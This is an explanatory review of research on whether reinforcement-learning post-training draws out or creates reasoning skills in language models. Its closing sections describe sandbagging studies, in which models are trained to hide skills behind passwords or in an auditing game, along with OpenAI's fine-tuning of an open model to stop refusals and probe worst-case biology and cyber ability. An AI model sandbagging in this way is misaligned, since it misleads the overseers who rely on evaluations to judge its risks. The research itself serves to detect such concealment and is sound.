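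A rival account holds that this bias is too small to matter and that the results depend on the strength of the starting model. Supporters note that random rewards sometimes help other models too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found such gains for Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, though Llama almost never writes code when solving them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

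Part of the effect may come from the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the instruction draws out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. The effect also depends on the starting model, since two versions of OLMo 2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical attempts and rewards.

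### Test problems that the model had seen

Wu and colleagues blame the random-reward gains mainly on contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and let them continue:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the problem word for word | Llama3.1-8B does so |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a US school competition (83 problems) | 42.2% | 0.0% |
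| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5, Qwen's share fell to 2.0%. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included many of the older problems. The test doesn't show whether Qwen also remembered the solutions, since it could have recalled a question and then worked it out. Either way, its score on those problems overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar ones.

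Contamination can make a weak intervention look powerful. If a model has memorized the solution to a test problem but often rambles or stops early, any change that makes it answer in its usual way will raise the score, even if neither the reward nor the training problem carries information about mathematics.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards on MATH500. That goes a little too far, because long arithmetic also differs from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing code or finishing a solution properly may help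 less with arithmetic.

Contamination can't explain all of the one-example result either. The score on Minerva Math, where Qwen reproduced almost no problems, rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. About two thirds of that gain also appeared when training rewarded answers only for being readable.

### Giving the starting model more attempts

Letting a starting model try each problem many times shows more directly what it can already do. Yue and colleagues did this in April 2025 for a range of models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They ran similar tests on programming problems and problems with images.

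With one attempt per problem, the trained models were well ahead. With more attempts, usually tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain this result, because Wu and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models could complete few Minerva problems from memory. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model also solved.

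Given many attempts at an AIME problem, a model can reach the right answer through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, because the answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the starting model could occasionally guess without any reasoning. Of the hardest problems left, the starting model had a sound solution for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but results on programming problems also suggest that luck doesn't explain the starting model's successes, since a program can hardly pass a full set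 of tests by chance.

How far the trained model falls behind depends on how long it has trained. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
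| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained and starting models score almost the same at 256 attempts, with the trained model slightly ahead on MATH500. It falls clearly behind on Omni-MATH only after longer training. Five other algorithms gave similar results at about the same stage, and three of them matched or slightly beat the starting model on the Omni-MATH test. The evidence that training makes existing solutions more frequent is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes others disappear.

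Other researchers have found that longer training can make more problems solvable. The experiments with test-time curricula also produced an exception, in which Qwen3-8B kept a lead of 22 points on AIME 2025 at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues' curves often cross in the range that includes 64 attempts, so the lead might not last. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a much larger scale would change their result. Their largest models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading developers. They did find one method, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, that kept the model ahead of its starting version at every number of attempts.

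### Why the hardest problems don't improve

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,500 problems and had it attempt each one 256 times before and after training. Among the training problems that the starting model had solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, the average success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points. Among those it had solved one to four times, the rate rose by 0.6 points. On the MATH500 test, the trained model never solved about one in six of the problems that the starting model had solved one to four times.

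The training method explains this pattern. Problems that the model rarely solves seldom provide a training signal, so the easier ones determine how the shared weights change. Those changes can incidentally make the rare solution to a hard problem even rarer. Targeted training reduces this effect by leaving out most other problems.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning lets the model write good solutions that it could not produce before. When they trained the starting model to imitate its own correct solutions, its test score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Training it instead to imitate correct solutions from the version trained with reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. The experiment doesn't quite prove their conclusion, because it used at most eight of the starting model's correct solutions per problem, and better ones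 may have been too rare to appear among them. But it shows that two models can solve the same problems and still differ in how well they solve them.

### The 29 problems that training fixed

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues combined such a test with a look inside the model. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, counting only its most likely response. When the starting model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once.

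| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

This is a clear but easy case of elicitation, because the problems are school exercises and the starting model already solved them in almost a quarter of its attempts. The result is weak evidence about problems that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts or never.

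Du and colleagues examined the internal activity of a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 13 points during training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features tied to the content of a problem, such as its objects and units, tended to weaken.

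They then strengthened the same features artificially in the starting model, without training it:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with the features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

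Strengthening the features reproduced the whole effect of this short training. The middle column shows a gain of only 3.3 points, well within the margin of error, but a researcher who looked only at the first column would conclude that training had more than tripled the model's ability.

Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, nearly all responses were in the required format, and the share of answers that were correct, regardless of format, had risen to 40.8%, from 30.0% in the starting model. Du and colleagues regard the 10.8 points as a modest but real gain in reasoning. In another test, they raised a starting model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8% with a prompt containing a few worked examples, close to the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH500, the same kind of prompt raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while training raised it to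 61.4%. Good prompting can therefore produce nearly all of the gain from training on easy problems, but much less of it on harder ones.

### When a rare success is a usable skill

Even if a starting model can find every solution that its trained version finds, the trained version may be much more useful. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts is little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. Majority voting doesn't help, because the correct answer will almost never be the most common one. If a program can check every attempt, as Lean does for proofs, a rare success is usable, but finding one still takes about 1,000 attempts.

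Training that only makes a model's existing ideas more frequent can also let it solve problems that the starting model would fail in any practical number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and the starting model finds each one independently once in 1,000 attempts. It will find both in the same attempt about once in a million. If training on simpler problems raises the chance of each idea to one half, the model will complete the proof in a quarter of its attempts. Pass@k on the simpler problems would not show this difference, because with several thousand attempts both models would score close to 100%.

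## Problem families on which the starting model scores zero

Problems that the starting model never solves are a harder test of the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, because the evidence for that view comes mostly from problems the model sometimes solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 742 programming puzzles of one type. The model solved no puzzles of this type before training, even with 128 attempts at each, and solved all 100 held-out puzzles afterwards. This result is among the strongest evidence that narrow training can add a capability.

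### One puzzle

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours, such as BRR for blue, red, red. The factory has stations called pullers, which remove the first colour on the tape and route the robot according to that colour, and painters, which add a colour to the end. The factory accepts robots that reach the exit and rejects those that it discards or that circle forever. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language and made up new puzzles for it. The prompt explains the language, since it could not have been in any model's training data.

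In the HAS family, the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given run of colours. In one puzzle, the run is BRRR. The starting model's program looks for a blue and then three reds, and rejects the tape at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR and would reject RBRRR at the first red. The trained model's program skips any reds until it finds a blue. If another blue interrupts a partial match, the program treats that blue as the start of a new match. On the tape BRBRRR, it drops the first two colours and finds the run in the last four.

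The starting model correctly described the task as pattern matching with a finite-state machine, but it got the details wrong and wrongly listed BBRRR as a tape that its program would accept. The printed program also omits the keywords that declare each station's type, so it may not have run at all. The model therefore had the general idea before training but could not turn it into a working program.

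### From partial credit to full credit

Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, the model made no progress, as expected when every attempt fails. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Here too, partial credit can reward useless programs, such as a factory that rejects every robot and so passes every test where rejection is correct.

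Sun and colleagues succeeded by training first with partial credit and then with the full-solution reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period in which a model seems to learn nothing.

The partial-credit stage probably helped by raising full solutions from practically absent to very rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, a success would occur about every 13 steps, and GRPO would give it a large advantage. The same procedure solves all the HAS puzzles, so a success on one makes success on the others more likely, and progress speeds up. Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixed training set, the model would rarely return to any one hard problem, which would dilute the signal.

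The sequence doesn't work for every family. In PREPEND, the factory has to put colours at the front of the tape, although painters add them only at the end. Partial scores rose a little, but no program was fully correct. Training on the REGEX family, where tapes must match a more general pattern, produced the same sudden rise as HAS, but performance collapsed when training went on too long. A 14-billion-parameter model from another developer also showed the sudden rise on HAS.

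Training on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with the right choice of puzzles. Sun and colleagues trained the model on some basic puzzles, then on either REGEX or COMPR, which treats the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. Although the two families are about equally difficult, the model trained on REGEX then learned HAS almost perfectly, while the success rate of the one trained on COMPR stayed low.

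### Harder, recombined and different problems

A held-out HAS puzzle differs from a training puzzle only in its run of colours. To test wider transfer, Sun and colleagues used BouncingSim, a task in which the model writes a program to compute where bouncing objects will be at a given time. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic scenes from six families, including rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The starting model could already solve some of these scenes, so they used the full-solution reward from the start. Success on the training scenes jumped to about 70% near step 200.

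| Test scenes | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| New scenes at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two features from training combined in one scene | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

Before training, the model had almost never solved the harder or combined scenes, so the training clearly carried over to problems it did not include. The result on combined scenes is the most impressive. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code, because a program can merge a part that handles rotation with a part that handles gravity. In an earlier benchmark, they found that models combined skills much less successfully in mathematics.

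A program that simulated the physics exactly should handle scenes with repeating motion as well as any others. The learned programs failed on these scenes, so they were probably less general than their scores on ordinary scenes suggest, although the prompts for these tests also had a somewhat different form. The starting model scored above zero on BouncingSim, so none of these figures show how far a skill learned from a zero start, like the one for HAS, would transfer.

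### School-level problems that small models fail 1,024 times

Manufactoria is an artificial game in which partial credit is easy to award. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a comparable test from ordinary high-school competition mathematics. They started with 53,682 problems from two public collections and kept those with whole-number answers. They then dropped any problem that a seven-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. A wrong answer key would make a problem look impossible, so they kept only the 184 problems for which a stronger model reproduced the given answer.

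They then gave 21 models, each with at most eight billion parameters, 1,024 attempts at each problem. At least one model failed 181 of the problems, and all 11 models they classed as starting models failed 41. People would not find most of these problems exceptionally hard. GPT-5 rated their difficulty for humans on a ten-point scale. The median rating is 4, and the hardest of the 41 is rated 6.5.

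The benchmark measures how many of its starting model's failures a trained model can solve, again with 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Training method | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
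| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Some of the successes in the first four rows may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. An unchanged model would therefore solve some of the problems on which it first scored zero if it were given another 1,024 attempts at each. A second run of the starting models would show how many, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

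The scores are low, even though practice on the test problems could also have inflated them. One of the two source collections was released with DeepScaleR, so that model had probably trained on many of these problems, yet it solved only six of the 115. The imitation results show that models of about this size can learn to solve such problems from worked solutions. As Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest, the difficulty for reinforcement learning may be in finding the first solutions. The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning is loose, though, because the starting models and training data also differ.

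Later studies of broad training on other problem sets mostly agree. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Yang counted a problem as beyond a model if the model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. He then took the share of problems that only the trained model solved and subtracted the share that only the starting model solved. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up after more attempts or a reading of the solutions. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a starting model failed all 64 attempts at ten of 30 problems, and its trained version solved none of the ten. The developers then cancelled a longer training run.

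Other results are more favourable. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports on a model trained partly on puzzles and tested on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 29 problems that its starting model had failed, but failed five that the starting model had solved. The training included supervised examples, but the stages after them gained 24 problems and lost nine. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a modified objective solved three problems that neither the starting model nor a GRPO-trained version did.

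The low figures for broad training are consistent with the HAS result. The released models trained on competition problems that require many different methods, so solving one problem may help little with the next. Reinforcement learning is most likely to go from zero to complete success on a narrow family of problems that share a method.

### How better steps make long solutions reachable

Like the proof that needed two rare ideas, a long solution can become reachable without the model learning any new step. If a solution takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a correct solution is pⁿ. Modest improvements in p then have a huge effect on long solutions:

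| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.8% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| 80% | 32.8% | 1.2% | 0.013% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 12.9% |

At 20 steps, increasing the reliability of each step from 70% to 95% raises the success rate about 450-fold. A model with 70% reliability needs about 1,250 attempts on average to solve the problem, and one with 95% needs fewer than three. With 128 attempts, the weaker model has a 90% chance of failing every time, so a researcher would probably record a score of zero. The 20-step column could also explain why progress looks sudden, since success stays near zero as reliability rises from 70% to 80% but increases by more than 23 points between 90% and 95%.

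Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this account with four invented or disguised systems of calculation. In one, letters stand for the digits of base-7 numbers. FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33, and the answer is BACK(ec). The others involve the rotors of a cipher machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

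Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training made the models worse at some single operations, especially Llama and Gemma, because it raised the average reward at the expense of skills they already had.

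Wang and colleagues also calculate that a model that fails 128 times could still have a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The evidence for HAS is stronger because the model failed across a whole family of puzzles. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, and its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Even that limit is well above the success rate expected for a 40-step solution when each step is 70% reliable.

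Experiments on ordinary mathematics support part of this account. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, trained small Qwen models on school competition problems and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each solution followed a correct plan and carried it out correctly. Even the smallest model usually had a correct plan. Training mostly improved execution, for instance by reducing mistakes in elementary arithmetic and logic. Yet with 64 attempts per problem, the trained model solved no test problem that the starting model had failed.

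The formula assumes that the model knows which steps to take, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The first assumption is the most doubtful for a research problem. If the proof depends on an idea the model never considers, making its other steps more reliable won't help.

### When training produces new steps

Training can also change the steps themselves. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied this in an artificial language, using a small model that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The rules let the model replace certain strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The task is to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time takes more tokens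 than that.

The starting model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, although the training set contained only easier problems. It had learned to combine rules, for example by replacing "bae" with "a" in one move. These combined moves became common only after thousands of training steps. They also depended on the earlier training, because a model that had seen many separate reductions but few in sequence never used combined moves reliably.

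Imitating successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. A model trained on its own correct solutions improved faster at first and then levelled off. Its solutions also contained new shortcuts, but many were invalid moves that had happened to appear in a solution with the right final answer. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, so it discourages moves that are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

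Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned from supervised examples to remove one gate at a time. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve 57 of 160 problems that were too long for that method, with 16 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a simplification that the training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine circuits. Like the simplifications that the training did require, this one involves a part of the circuit that always has the same value.

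The training in these experiments is hard to describe as merely making existing solutions more frequent, but the length limit matters. The starting model could in principle solve many of the "impossible" problems step by step if it had more space. Training added a shorter method, and whether that made a problem newly solvable or just quicker to solve depends on the limit the experimenters chose.

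### Whether this is a new capability

Wang and colleagues argue that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, so training that makes a long solution reachable gives the model a new capability. Someone who thinks training only sharpens existing abilities can reply that the model could already do every step and has learned no new mathematics. Both descriptions fit the 20-step example, and under Li and Liu's definition, which one applies again depends on how many attempts are allowed. At 40 steps, the starting model would need about 1.6 million attempts on average to succeed, so for most users the trained model can do something new.

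Knowing which other problems should have become easier is more useful for judging an announced result. If training made common steps more reliable, other long problems built from those steps should also become easier, including some outside the training family. If training taught one procedure, such as restarting a partial match in HAS, the benefit may be limited to problems that need that procedure. Tests outside the family can help to separate these two explanations, but the score within the family can't, because it would be high in either case.

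### What held-out members of a family prove

The trained model wrote correct programs for runs of colours that were not in its training set, so it had learned a procedure rather than memorised answers. It solved all 100 test puzzles. If those puzzles are a fair sample, the model very probably solves more than 97% of HAS puzzles.

The perfect score is little evidence of whether the model can find other procedures. One method solves all 100 puzzles, so they count as roughly one success for that purpose. Testing the model on another 1,000 puzzles from the same generator would make the estimate for HAS more precise, but wouldn't show how the model would do on PREPEND. Similarly, a model that trains on variants of a conjecture and then proves held-out variants has learned a method that works on those variants. That method may be valuable mathematics, but the proofs don't show whether the model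 can handle a conjecture that needs a different method.

It can also be hard to tell where a family ends. REGEX and COMPR use the same game and the same language, but only REGEX prepared the model for HAS. How similar a test problem looks to the training set may not show whether it needs the same method. Success on many problems that require different methods is therefore more convincing evidence of ability outside a family than success on a single problem that merely looks different.

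## Models trained to hide a skill, and how much training recovers it

When a model fails a problem 128 times and then solves it after training, nobody knows for certain what it could do beforehand, because even thousands of attempts test only the prompts that someone thought to use. Some safety researchers avoid this uncertainty by deliberately hiding an ability. They train a model that can do a task to do it badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. The model's performance with the password shows what it can do, so they can measure how much of the ability each method recovers.

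These experiments are meant to check safety evaluations, in which developers test a model for dangerous abilities. An evaluation is misleading if the model can do more than it shows, either because the prompt is poor or because the model is concealing its ability ("sandbagging"). Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to bring out an ability: prompting a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task. Fine-tuning on the task is a form of targeted training, so these experiments also help show how to interpret a gain from such training.

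### Recovering a password-locked skill

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the method of hiding a model's skill behind a password in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). For programming, they trained a capable seven-billion-parameter model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker one-billion-parameter model. They did the same for competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

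The hidden skills were easy to recover from good demonstrations. In programming and mathematics, training on four worked solutions did almost as well as training on 512, and both brought the model close to its level with the password. A single solution was often enough to recover most of the skill. Four examples can hardly teach a model to program, so the training must have elicited a skill the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a multiple-choice answer, one letter out of four, conveys much less than a full solution.

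Recovery was incomplete when the demonstrations were poor. Training the locked model on solutions from Llama-7B, an older model, made it better than Llama-7B but often left it far below its performance with the password, no matter how many solutions it trained on. In the code-explanation task, training on the reference explanations also left a large gap. Training on explanations written by the capable model closed nearly all of that gap, so the locked model had the skill but the reference explanations had failed to bring it out.

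Unsolved research problems have no demonstrations to learn from, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with a reward of 1 or 0. One method ran for 50 rounds, and in each round the model wrote 640 solutions and was trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code explanation. It recovered less in mathematics, where the locked model had been trained to imitate a model so weak that there were few correct solutions to reinforce. When the locked model had learned to output random tokens, reinforcement learning could not recover the skill.

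This is the same dead zone as in ordinary training, but here the researchers know the model has the skill. A model that scores zero throughout a reinforcement learning run may therefore still be able to solve the problems. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then had some successes that reinforcement learning could build on.

Naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover than deliberately locked ones. The capable models had been specially prepared for most of these tasks before they were locked, which probably kept the skill easy to recover. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

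### Prompting compared with training

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested elicitation under harder conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid skills, and a second team had to identify the two. The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

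An analysis after the game allows a direct comparison of prompting and training. One of the two models, Oak, hid its skill at 78 computer-security puzzles, of which it solved 28% by default:

| Condition | Gain over Oak's default score (points) |
|---|---|
| A different prompt, without the password | +8 |
| The password | +13 |
| Training on one correct demonstration | +35 |
| For comparison, the original model before the locking | +28 |

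Prompting recovered about three fifths of the hidden skill. Training recovered all of it and added another 22 points, so treating the whole gain from training as hidden skill would overestimate that skill almost threefold. Part of the extra gain may be ability that Oak lost when it was made from the original model, because even with the password it scored 15 points below that model. After training, Oak scored about seven points above the original model, a difference of five or six puzzles. That difference could be luck, especially since the method keeps whichever stage of training scores best on the test. Oak may instead have learned something from the demonstration, which came from a stronger model.

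Prompting also gave misleading results. The second team tried 16 system prompts, including a prayer, a psalm and instructions to do badly. Some models without hidden skills improved when given irrelevant text. Cedar, the other model with hidden skills, gained less from prompting than two of the models without them. Training on a single demonstration always raised Cedar's performance above the level it reached with the password.

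However, the demonstration had to come from the right task. Training Oak on a reasoning question raised its score on that kind of question by seven points but did not raise its score on the security puzzles. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much wider transfer, with demonstrations from one subject usually recovering hidden skills in others. Because transfer can be narrow, a model's failure to improve after training on related problems is weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

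*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes training on demonstrations as the most widely used method for recovering a hidden skill, and uses it as a baseline for newer techniques.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so testing only the released version may understate the risk. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, later used in TTT-Discover, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing requests and to improve it in each field, with web browsing available. They compared the results with those of o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time,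 and of other open models.

Biology scores rose substantially. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the trained model still scored below experts, even though the training had targeted that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3.

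In cybersecurity, the model's score on harder, unseen challenges rose slightly after it trained on 264 competition challenges, but the increase was within the margin of error. Every model scored 0% on a set of simulated networks without hints. Having the model imitate successful solutions, or choose among several possible next actions, added at most four points. More attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching 75% on the harder challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

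The paper attributes most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to browsing. Neither made much difference in cybersecurity, because the model had never refused those tasks and browsing rarely helped with them. Its failures there came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Extensive earlier reinforcement learning had already worked on those weaknesses, so targeted reinforcement learning on a few hundred challenges added little.

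OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. High is OpenAI's threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. But there was no password to unlock the model's full ability for comparison, so the small gain in cybersecurity could mean either that the model had little more ability to uncover or that the training failed to uncover it. The researchers acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have brought out more.

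The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss-120b with other open models without giving those models the same training, which they say understates what those models could do. The trained gpt-oss-120b was generally the most capable open model in biology, but part of its lead may come from the extra training. The researchers did give OpenAI's o4-mini the same training against refusals, and it did about as well on the biology tests as gpt-oss-120b. The two models also perform similarly in general, so gpt-oss-120b apparently lost little from having several of its biology data sets cut roughly in half.

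### Training that teaches the skill

Training strong enough to reveal a skill may also teach it, and Oak's excess gain is an example of this general problem. Greenblatt and colleagues face a similar problem with prompts. They count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to act as a professional translator from French is reasonable, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the prompt then supplies the skill.

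In one test in the auditing game, the models had to win or draw at noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. Maple, an honest model, succeeded in 5% of games. With one successful game shown in the prompt, it succeeded in 48%, which the second team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. Training on one game brought most models close to 100%. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the game's controls correctly, but a model could also win every time by copying the moves it had seen. Similarly, when a model trains on a single target problem, a high final score may reflect one memorised answer.

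Imitation and reinforcement learning can each either teach a skill or elicit one, as Li and Liu point out, so the kind of training doesn't show which happened. The amount a model has to learn is a better clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. When a model gives the right answer a probability p, encoding that answer takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none. For each training example, they count the bits needed just before the model trains on it and subtract the average number the trained model needs on new examples. The excess description length is the sum of these differences.

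Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.5 bits after ten examples, so it absorbs 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, with an average loss 0.75 bits above its final level, so it absorbs 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably had the skill already, while the second probably had to learn it.

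*Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in one example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the skill is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. But fast learning doesn't prove that a skill was hidden, since a model can also learn a simple new rule or a winning sequence of moves from one example. The measure is defined for training on known answers, so it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning.

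### A control model that lacks the skill

A more direct check is to give the same training to a control model known to lack the skill. If the control improves as much as the model under test, the training can explain the gain. If the model under test improves much more, it probably had some hidden ability before the training.

In the auditing game, the control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that the second team knew to be honest. Training it on one demonstration raised its score on a group of reasoning tasks by ten points, and so did training it on a programming example, so a gain of that size on those tasks is not evidence of a hidden skill. Another honest model, Baobab, also gained ten points on a set of science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. A third honest model, Yew, was the control with inactive layers added to make it look nine times as large. The team expected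 a model of that size to do better, so they put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. They ran out of time to train it, but Taylor and colleagues conclude that training would probably have corrected the mistake.

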